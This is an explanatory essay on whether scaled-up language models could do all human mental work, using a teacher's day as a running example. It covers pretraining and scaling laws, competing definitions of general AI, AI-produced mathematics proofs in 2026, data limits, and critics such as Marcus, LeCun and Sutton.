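# Can scaled-up language models do everything people do, from mathematics to teaching?

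## What is being asked, and of which systems

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. General AI, which most sources call "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that can do the full range of mental work people do. Researchers disagree about whether language models can become general AI.

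One morning a teacher explains to a class of ten-year-olds why a quarter is smaller than a third, although four is more than three. While they practise, she sees that a boy who was calling out wrong guesses on Monday has stopped guessing and is drawing in the margin of his book. She gives him a question she knows he will get right. After lunch two girls come in from the playground blaming each other. The teacher has ten minutes to settle a dispute whose outcome will affect her class for the rest of the year. After school she phones the boy's mother, whom she has met twice, and has to explain that he is giving up, in a way that doesn't sound like a complaint.

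A language model can explain the fractions and draft the phone call, and with a synthetic voice it could perhaps make the call. It could suggest ways to handle the quarrel if someone described it, though the girls might not care what it suggested. The boy is a harder case because nobody has asked about him.

The question of whether language models can do everything people do contains three separate questions. The first is whether systems of this kind could do it at all, given any amount of improvement. The second is whether scaling alone would be enough, meaning more of what developers already do, without a new basic design. The third is when they could do it, if the answer is yes.

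A researcher may believe that some descendant of today's models could run a classroom, but that it would first need a way of learning on the job that extra computing does not supply. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, lists common sense, original thinking and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training has ended) as things the present approach might lack. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, dismisses most claims of this sort but finds two of them plausible: that the approach lacks continual learning, and that it lacks sample efficiency (the ability to acquire a skill from few examples). He also thinks general AI within a decade is a serious possibility, so people can doubt that scaling is enough without expecting general AI to arrive late.

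The date depends on which milestone is meant, since a system might work in a laboratory years before any school uses it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff, attributes much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement to differing targets or definitions. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions, so clearer terms will reduce the disagreement but not end it.

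### How a current system is made

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer cuts books, web pages and computer code into short pieces, often parts of words, and feeds them to a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At every position in the text, the network gives each possible next piece a probability. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that piece. In the sentence "three quarters of eight is six", the error on "six" is about 1.39 if the network gave it a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gave it 0.5.

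A network that can work out fractions will predict a school textbook better than one that cannot, so over a very large number of corrections, training moves the parameters toward that ability. Nobody writes a rule for fractions into the program. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a pupil's question, it may well produce four more questions, as a worksheet would.

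Reinforcement learning changes those habits, usually after developers have trained the model to imitate a set of good answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer marks each one, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to add three quarters and one sixth, the scorer can be a few lines of code that check for eleven twelfths. If the task is to reply to a discouraged child, the scorer has to be a person, which is slower, or a second model trained to imitate people's opinions, which is easier to fool. The method therefore works best for checkable tasks, those whose results a person or a program can mark right or wrong quickly and cheaply.

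Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has said that better pretraining makes every later training step easier, because a more capable model needs to make fewer mistakes before it learns (R&D World, 2026). He is describing his own company's product, but his claim is what one would expect, because a model that never produces a right answer gives the scorer nothing to reward.

The finished model can spend time thinking about a question before it answers. It writes out its working, sometimes at great length, and may try an approach, check it and drop it. This uses extra computing for that one answer but doesn't change the model's parameters. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), there is substantial evidence that such internal working helps AI systems.

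An ordinary program around the model provides its tools and memory. The model writes a command, such as a web search, a calculation or a request to open a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text. The program can also save notes when a conversation ends and give them to the model when the next one begins. The notes are needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its parameters normally stop changing when training ends. Burnell and colleagues remark that many current systems learn only during training or from the text in front of them. An assistant that had tutored the boy since September would therefore have only its notes as a record of the September lessons.

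To ask whether AI could do a teacher's job, we have to decide which of these things to judge. Burnell and colleagues argue for judging the whole system, including the model's instructions, tools and modules, because that is what people use and because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit that, awkwardly, the intelligence we credit to a model then depends on the program around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

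Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *A Definition of AGI*. They call long inputs and search tools "capability contortions", meaning strengths that cover for a weakness. They argue that feeding a model its whole history as text takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Search finds facts in a database, which is different from remembering what happened between two people. This objection is very serious for teaching, because a teacher works with the same thirty pupils for a year. Whether better note-keeping can meet it is an empirical question, and Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about the systems of 2025.

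### Why "scaling" has grown wider

For some years, scaling meant pretraining larger networks on more text with more computing power, which reduced prediction error along regular curves (the "scaling laws"). Developers have since also put increasing amounts of computing power into reinforcement learning and thinking time, and let models take longer sequences of steps with tools. They still call all of this scaling because they keep the basic design, raise some quantity and measure what improves. In this wide sense, scaling is any improvement that comes from adding computing power, data, parameters, reinforcement learning or thinking time without inventing a new kind of system. Tools fit this definition less neatly, because letting a model search fifty times instead of five is scaling, but someone first had to build the search engine.

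Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the approach, defines scaling more narrowly. According to R&D World's account of his October 2025 lecture, he means the principle that more data and computing reliably produce smarter models, and he thinks this trend, which he compares to Moore's Law in computer chips, has already begun to fade. A sceptic who uses that definition can accept that newer systems are much better but deny that scaling made them so. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs people to set tasks and build scorers, and a model that calls a calculator is already something of a hybrid, because the calculator is conventional software. Marcus recommends hybrids with specialised parts.

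Part of this dispute is about who gets credit for the successes, but the rest matters a good deal for teaching. Extra computing in pretraining, if it helps, may help with everything the text covers, whereas a scorer for proofs helps mainly with proofs. If every kind of work needs its own scorer or tool, then success in mathematics is little evidence that a model could supervise a playground, for which nobody has a scorer. If training on checkable tasks also improves work that no one can check, the wider use of "scaled-up" is fair.

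Some cases are borderline. To address the lack of lasting memory, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that would keep adjusting a model's parameters based on its experience. One could call that a new design or a modest extension of the old one, and the answer to the question about scaling alone would depend on that choice.

### What counts as general

Definitions of general AI differ enough to move forecasts by decades. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The definitions also differ in how much they require of a system that has to deal with people.

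Hendrycks and colleagues define general AI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems on ten broad abilities, from mathematics to long-term memory storage, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 signifies general AI. The abilities are derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Newer models have appeared since, so these scores don't show what current systems can do. Marcus is one of the paper's authors, which suggests that people can agree on what general AI is while disagreeing about how to build it.

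Social ability gets few points in this scheme, and they are spread across several sections. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows, believes, wants or feels, is worth two points out of a hundred, and GPT-5 gets both. A sample question describes a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside and asks whether the shopper who picks it up is likely to know. Hendrycks and colleagues place understanding of other people's feelings under common sense, and recognition of emotion in faces under image captioning. One of their sample items asks for ways to get a reluctant child to go to school, but it tests how fluently the system produces ideas, not whether they would work. The memory section, which includes questions about what somebody said yesterday or last week, may be the part most relevant to the teacher's year with her class.

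*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, finds that this approach leaves open whether good performance on request is enough. Test items are requests, but a system would have to bring up the boy drawing in his margin without being asked. It might answer every question about him correctly and still never raise the subject.

Burnell and colleagues give social ability a much larger place. Social cognition is one of their ten faculties, alongside memory and reasoning, and it covers both understanding social situations and responding to them appropriately. It includes reading faces, tone and posture; theory of mind; and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report what share of those people it outperforms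 in each faculty. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence, so excellence in mathematics would not make up for weak social cognition.

This is still a plan for measurement, though. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues name social cognition among the areas where the available tests have large gaps. Their list also has no exact match for what a teacher does when settling a playground quarrel. It includes "conflict resolution", but they use the term for managing competing impulses within one mind and say they do not mean the social kind. Negotiation is closer, although the teacher is not a party to the quarrel. They also insist that no set of cognitive tests replaces trying the system in the work itself.

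*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI specialists, practised forecasters and the public, defines the AI system in question by its performance across occupations. The system must be on sale and, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperform the professional at the 90th percentile, by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The wording leaves open whether teaching is a primarily non-physical occupation. If it is not, the definition does not cover teaching. If it is, and a teacher's week contains, say, fifty such tasks, a system could fall short on five and still qualify, and those five might include handling a quarrel or a phone call. In a note, the Institute paraphrases the definition as beating top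 human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard than the 90th percentile but is vaguer about the share of tasks.

Older definitions based on work are even looser. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in a collection of definitions by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without being able to teach, since most of the economy's value might well lie outside classrooms.

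Top-Expert-Dominating AI sets the highest bar of the four. It is AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which is how the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines "AGI". The definition doesn't mention social work. If calming two angry children is a cognitive task, the AI must do it as well as the best teachers, unless it is one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows. The project's model mainly tracks how far AI can automate research on AI software, and the project itself calls the step from there to general ability "very rough". The model's dates for this milestone therefore rest on hardly any evidence about classrooms.

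How far a definition forgives social failure depends partly on arithmetic. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, between 0 and 1, and $Q$ gives the weight of each task. If social tasks make up a tenth of the weight, a model that scores 0 on them and 1 on everything else averages 0.9, which sounds nearly complete. Dhar and colleagues recognize this weakness of a simple average and also want to know how success declines as tasks get harder. Requiring a system to reach the standard in every faculty is another way to avoid the problem, because a single zero is enough to fail.

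A system that equals a well-educated adult on every one of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, including memory, is general AI by their definition. As a teacher, it would perform roughly like such an adult facing thirty children for the first time. It would not outperform nine in ten teachers (or nine in ten tax lawyers, if teaching doesn't count), so it would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and fall even further short of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Conversely, a system that outperformed those professionals with the help of excellent notes might score zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, which would limit its total to 90.

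### Four views

Some researchers think that language models, scaled in the wide sense, will come to do all of this work, including the social part. Others think that scaling does not provide some capacities that general intelligence needs, such as learning on the job or from few examples. A third group thinks that what people do, especially with one another, is too complex for a machine to learn from data. A fourth group expects present systems to fall short but to become good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing.

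## The case that scaling will get there

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer in 2026 that the company had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go, and that they would go all the way to general AI, as Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports. He also spoke of a "line of sight" to much better models due that year, in Big Technology's version, or to general AI itself, a bolder claim, in The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*. OpenAI has acted on this belief by giving up video generation, which according to The Decoder it sees as "a different branch of the tech tree", and concentrating on language models.

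Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that larger training runs bring smoothly better results across many kinds of mental work. For example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important programming tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. He invented these figures to illustrate that each tenfold rise in spending buys about the same improvement. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and occasionally find something new to scale, most recently reinforcement learning. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning was showing the same regular gains as pretraining. He still had doubts about tasks whose results nobody can verify, such as writing a novel.

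Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, names four drivers of progress in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025): larger pretrained models, reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason, longer thinking time, and software that lets them use tools to carry out long tasks. He expected all four to continue until 2028 and perhaps until 2032, after which limits on money, electricity and chips would start to slow progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made an earlier version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that more computing and better methods were each multiplying models' effective computing power by about three every year. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and teaching them to reason, and concluded that general AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

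Those who expect scaled-up language models to do everything people do share a four-step argument. A network's prediction error falls predictably as developers scale it up. To predict text well, the network has to model whatever produced the text, including people. It therefore gains skills as its error falls. Reinforcement learning and time to think before answering then add the abilities that it doesn't get from text.

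### How the error falls

Researchers call the average prediction error the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. People know it as the Chinchilla law, after the model they went on to build:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

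$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody could predict exactly what people write. The term $A/N^a$ is the extra loss from having a finite network, and $B/D^b$ the extra loss from having finite text. The exponents $a$ and $b$ determine how fast those two terms shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues put $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $B$ at 410.7, $a$ at 0.34 and $b$ at 0.28.

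Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives the following results for those numbers, and for one or both multiplied by ten.

| | Loss from finite network | Loss from finite text | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.201 | 1.891 |
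| Ten times the text | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 1.859 |
| Ten times both | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the last row takes about 100 times as much as the first. That increase halves the reducible part of the loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but the total loss hardly changes. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the network gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

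Defenders of scaling argue that a small fall in average error from a hundredfold increase in scale can reflect a large gain on the hard tokens, because most tokens are easy. Even a small network can predict that "once upon a" leads to "time". The remaining error is concentrated where the next word depends on a calculation, a plot or what somebody is thinking.

The formula is less exact than its constants suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Their fit puts $E$ at 1.82, $A$ at 482, $B$ at 2,085, $a$ at 0.348 and $b$ at 0.366. With these values the same hundredfold step takes the reducible loss from 0.157 to 0.069, so it still falls by more than half. But the floor, $E$, is 0.13 higher than Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, which is about as much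 as the hundredfold step lowers the loss under their constants. Loss falls regularly with scale, but nobody knows how far it is from the floor.

### From loss to skill

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has explained the second step with a detective story. Suppose the detective says "The murderer is" on the last page, and the network has to predict the name. To predict it well, the network has to use the clues. The same is true of a lesson transcript in which a boy says that a quarter is bigger than a third because four is more than three, and the teacher then asks him to compare a fifth with a quarter. A network that has in some way represented the boy's mistake will predict that he says "a fifth", and it will have a lower loss than a network that has learned only correct arithmetic and predicts "a quarter".

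An experiment shows that prediction alone can produce such a representation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the step can happen, though Othello, with its 64 squares and exact rules, is much simpler to represent than a discouraged child.

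Skills can also appear suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly. If a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the proof in about 0.5% of attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that rises to about 60%. Someone who grades only complete proofs would therefore see almost no progress for years, then a sudden jump.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that one number describes most of the growth in its models' abilities. That number is log-perplexity, another name for the loss, measured on material that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of written-out reasoning. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to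 solve open problems in mathematics. These losses mean that the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

The series supports the argument less firmly than he suggests. He explains in a note that the test material is OpenAI's own computer code. Better prediction of code is a plausible sign of better reasoning, but it doesn't measure how well a model predicts people. The values also aren't comparable with the Chinchilla figures, because the test material differs and so does the way the models divide up text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asks whether lower loss caused the better mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at the same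 time and the two would have gone together either way. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI has little held-out data. The only outside comparison so far is from Microsoft, which ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same material and reported 0.819.

Even if the link between loss and skill is real, it may not let anyone predict which skill comes next. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. They found that predictability declines in the steps from a model's loss to its test score. On a question with four options, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong one 0.01,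 with the rest going to other text, so it picks correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 0.30 but one wrong answer 0.35. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.2 instead of 3.9, yet it gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score requires knowing how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, which the usual scaling laws don't cover.

Defenders can reply that forecasts of this kind have sometimes worked. Before GPT-4 was ready, OpenAI predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing. But small models could already solve some of those problems, so there was a trend to extend. For skills that no model yet has, Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the new abilities would appear at those values. This weakens timetables more than the belief that models will keep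 gaining skills. But defenders who can't predict which skills a lower loss will bring have no basis for promising that models will learn to handle a playground quarrel.

### Practice and thinking time

Text mostly records finished work. A published proof leaves out the approaches that failed, and a lesson plan leaves out the student's reaction that made the teacher abandon it. Reinforcement learning can supply the missing attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers to checkable problems, without showing it any worked solutions to imitate. The model's success rate on a hard American school math competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its written working grew longer as training went on.

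On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 at predicting the test material, although almost three years separate them. If so, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and large gains in pretraining resumed only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI agrees that log-perplexity doesn't capture these gains, since reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without changing its score. The result is mixed for Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, because progress continued but came mostly from the factor he had found hardest to quantify.

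The Epoch Capabilities Index, which is produced outside the companies, shows the same thing. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year. The best score among models that don't reason at length has risen by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and its o3 scored about 147 seven months later, with a margin of a few points either way. Many of the tests behind the index consist of checkable tasks, so one would expect a method that rewards checkable answers to raise scores steadily.

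### The mathematics of 2026

Scaling has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with definite answers. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of its top tier. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier exhausted as a test. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch issued a corrected edition in between after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

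By then the laboratories had moved on to unsolved problems. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing questions. On 8 September the company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that the equations of smooth fluid motion can break down. The question had been open for about 90 years and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on it for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

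Lean is a programming language in which each step of a proof is explicit enough for a small program to check. Outsiders could take these claims seriously so quickly because of Lean. People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the famous problem. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, nobody outside OpenAI had independently verified the result.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription, and that many of the proofs, though not all, are in Lean. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems tried, most of them with a single prompt. OpenAI has withdrawn three, none of which had a Lean proof. The model failed on most of the problems,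 but its success rate, about one in eleven counting groups or one in six counting manuscripts, is remarkable for open problems.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are spread. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT did his own check and confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions.

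The work was a collaboration. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge says that near the end it "far outpaced" him. He admits he hasn't yet mastered the parts Claude supplied. The first version ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi.

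International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted by the result but noted that no human fully understands the proof. In early December the Clay Institute had still not decided about the prize, and its president says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

Within days of that proof, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 claim that certain easily described calculations have no efficient shortcut. Anthropic's paper lists an internal Claude model as its author. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the paper's documentation stated that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that it has passed three independent checking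 programs. OpenAI also published nine more papers, one of which claims to determine exactly how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers must grow with their size. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now presumes that any proof from these laboratories is correct until he hears otherwise, because they back their claims with the proof-checking software Lean.

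This record shows that language models can do more than recombine what people have already proved. It is less clear how much scaling contributed, because the systems are internal and outsiders cannot check the companies' claims that they used no new basic design. OpenAI attributes its steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, which does not settle how much each contributed.

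Another doubt is whether solving problems is all that mathematicians do. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had hoped that AI would serve his field as a microscope serves biology. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, he worries that it is instead producing answers without insight into why an approach works. He adds that the companies rarely publish the failed attempts from which later ideas grow. Root.cz sees signs of more than problem-solving, because many of the November results draw on a shared framework from the geometry of tensors. thezvi reports a dispute over whether one of OpenAI's papers builds new theory, since critics say that it should have cited earlier work.

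### Text and money

Scaling by the Chinchilla law requires more text at every step, and the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. With the law's original constants, training on all of it would reduce the part of the loss due to finite text from 0.163, the value for Chinchilla, to 0.036. After that, a bigger network could reduce only the part of the loss due to finite network size.

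Developers have several ways to stretch the supply of training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training on fresh text. Models can also write new training material, and a scorer can remove the errors. This works extremely well for mathematics, because the proof checker Lean can check any number of machine-written proofs. It works less well for lessons, which have no such checker. Also, little of what teachers and children say to each other was ever written down.

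Toby Ord objects to the cost of scaling. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that, on OpenAI's early curves, halving the loss took about a million times as much computing. The Chinchilla formula implies a smaller increase because it sets aside the irreducible part of the loss, but the computing required still multiplies with each halving. If each hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss, cutting it to a quarter takes 10,000 times the computing, and cutting it to an eighth takes a million times. At constant prices, a $100 million training run would cost $1 trillion after the first two halvings.

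Reinforcement learning may scale worse than pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from the companies' own charts that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining. He argues that the early gains took little computing only because developers started from so little.

Part of the reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given loss. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that this amount had fallen by half about every eight months since 2012. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined physical limits and concluded that electricity and chips would probably allow training runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, if investors would pay hundreds of billions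 of dollars. By the formula, that increase is enough for two more halvings.

Defenders of scaling can also point out that Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign yet of the slowdown that Ord's figures might suggest. But by Ord's argument, the index should rise in a straight line as long as spending multiplies every year, as it has. His objection will matter when spending can no longer multiply, which Todd estimates could begin as early as 2028.

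## The case that scale leaves out capacities general intelligence needs

Ord's objection concerns the price of scaling. Other researchers think scaled-up language models would fall short even with unlimited money, because their training leaves out something that people have. These researchers accept that a machine could do all the mental work people do, but they disagree with each other about what today's machines lack.

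Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He would keep neural networks but train them to predict what happens in the world instead of what comes next in a text.

Marcus thinks networks alone do not reliably form abstract rules. In the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. Most people would have guessed the rule was to copy every digit. He recommends hybrids that join networks to symbolic programs, which can represent such a rule and apply it to any number. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was general AI, as Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reports.

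François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this definition, a system that has practised more deserves less credit for the same score.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, emphasise learning from one's own experience. Sutton now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Byrnes expects human-level AI to use an entirely different algorithm, efficient enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip.

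Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has a longer and more practical list. In October 2025 he told Patel that models lacked continual learning and handled images and computers poorly. He called these problems tractable and guessed that solving them would take a decade. According to Mowshowitz's account in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy based that estimate on 15 years of experience and intuition. Some doubters can't say what is missing. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, an essay from 2025, mentions memory, judgement and insight, but calls all of them debatable.

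### Learning from few examples

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) compares how much language people and models take in to show how far models trail people in sample efficiency. At about 2,000 words an hour, a child hears and reads some 200 million tokens before adulthood. Developers train the best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion has had 50,000 times as much language as an eighteen-year-old, and one trained on 200 trillion has had a million times as much.

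A bigger network learns more from each token, but the Chinchilla law limits how much of this gap size can close. In the law, a network's limited size and its limited training text each add to its loss. Making the network infinitely large would remove the first part, so it could reach the same total loss with less text. With the law's original constants, Chinchilla would then need about 320 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, a reduction of a little over four times. Patel puts the reduction at about ten times for a model with the ideal balance of size and text. Both are tiny compared with a factor of 50,000. The law only describes networks trained in the present way, so it doesn't rule out a better training method.

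The gap matters most for work that leaves few records. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives the example of psychotherapy. Privacy keeps sessions off the internet, and even lecturers struggle to find recordings for their students. A learner that needs a thousand times as many examples as a student will not find enough. The same is true of phone calls between teachers and parents.

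Bouchard's other example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II. He says that it played against itself for 60,000 years, over 2,500 times his generous estimate of a professional's playing time. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that argues against this line of thought, puts the self-play at 13,300 years, which would make the ratio about 580. In November 2025, Bouchard also asked why no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any field. Language models did so in mathematics in 2026. His argument about scarce data doesn't depend on that claim, but he should now be less confident that general AI before the end of 2032 is less than 0.1% likely.

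According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, most such comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent about 17 years learning about objects, roads and other people. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised familiar objects, such as ladders and monsters, in a simple video game. When they masked the main visual cues together, people's completion time rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. People learn games quickly partly because they already know what objects like ladders are for. The essay adds that what a child sees, hears and touches may amount to as many tokens as a frontier model's training data.

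Byrnes, replying in the comments, accepts the point about the teenager but says that nobody has an algorithm that could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years of exploring virtual worlds and watching videos. If one existed, he says, the self-driving companies would have used it. He and Patel also point out that people born blind or deaf take in far less sensory data and are just as intelligent. The essay's author concedes that a few ideas about how to learn are still missing, so the two sides disagree mostly about how strange those ideas will be.

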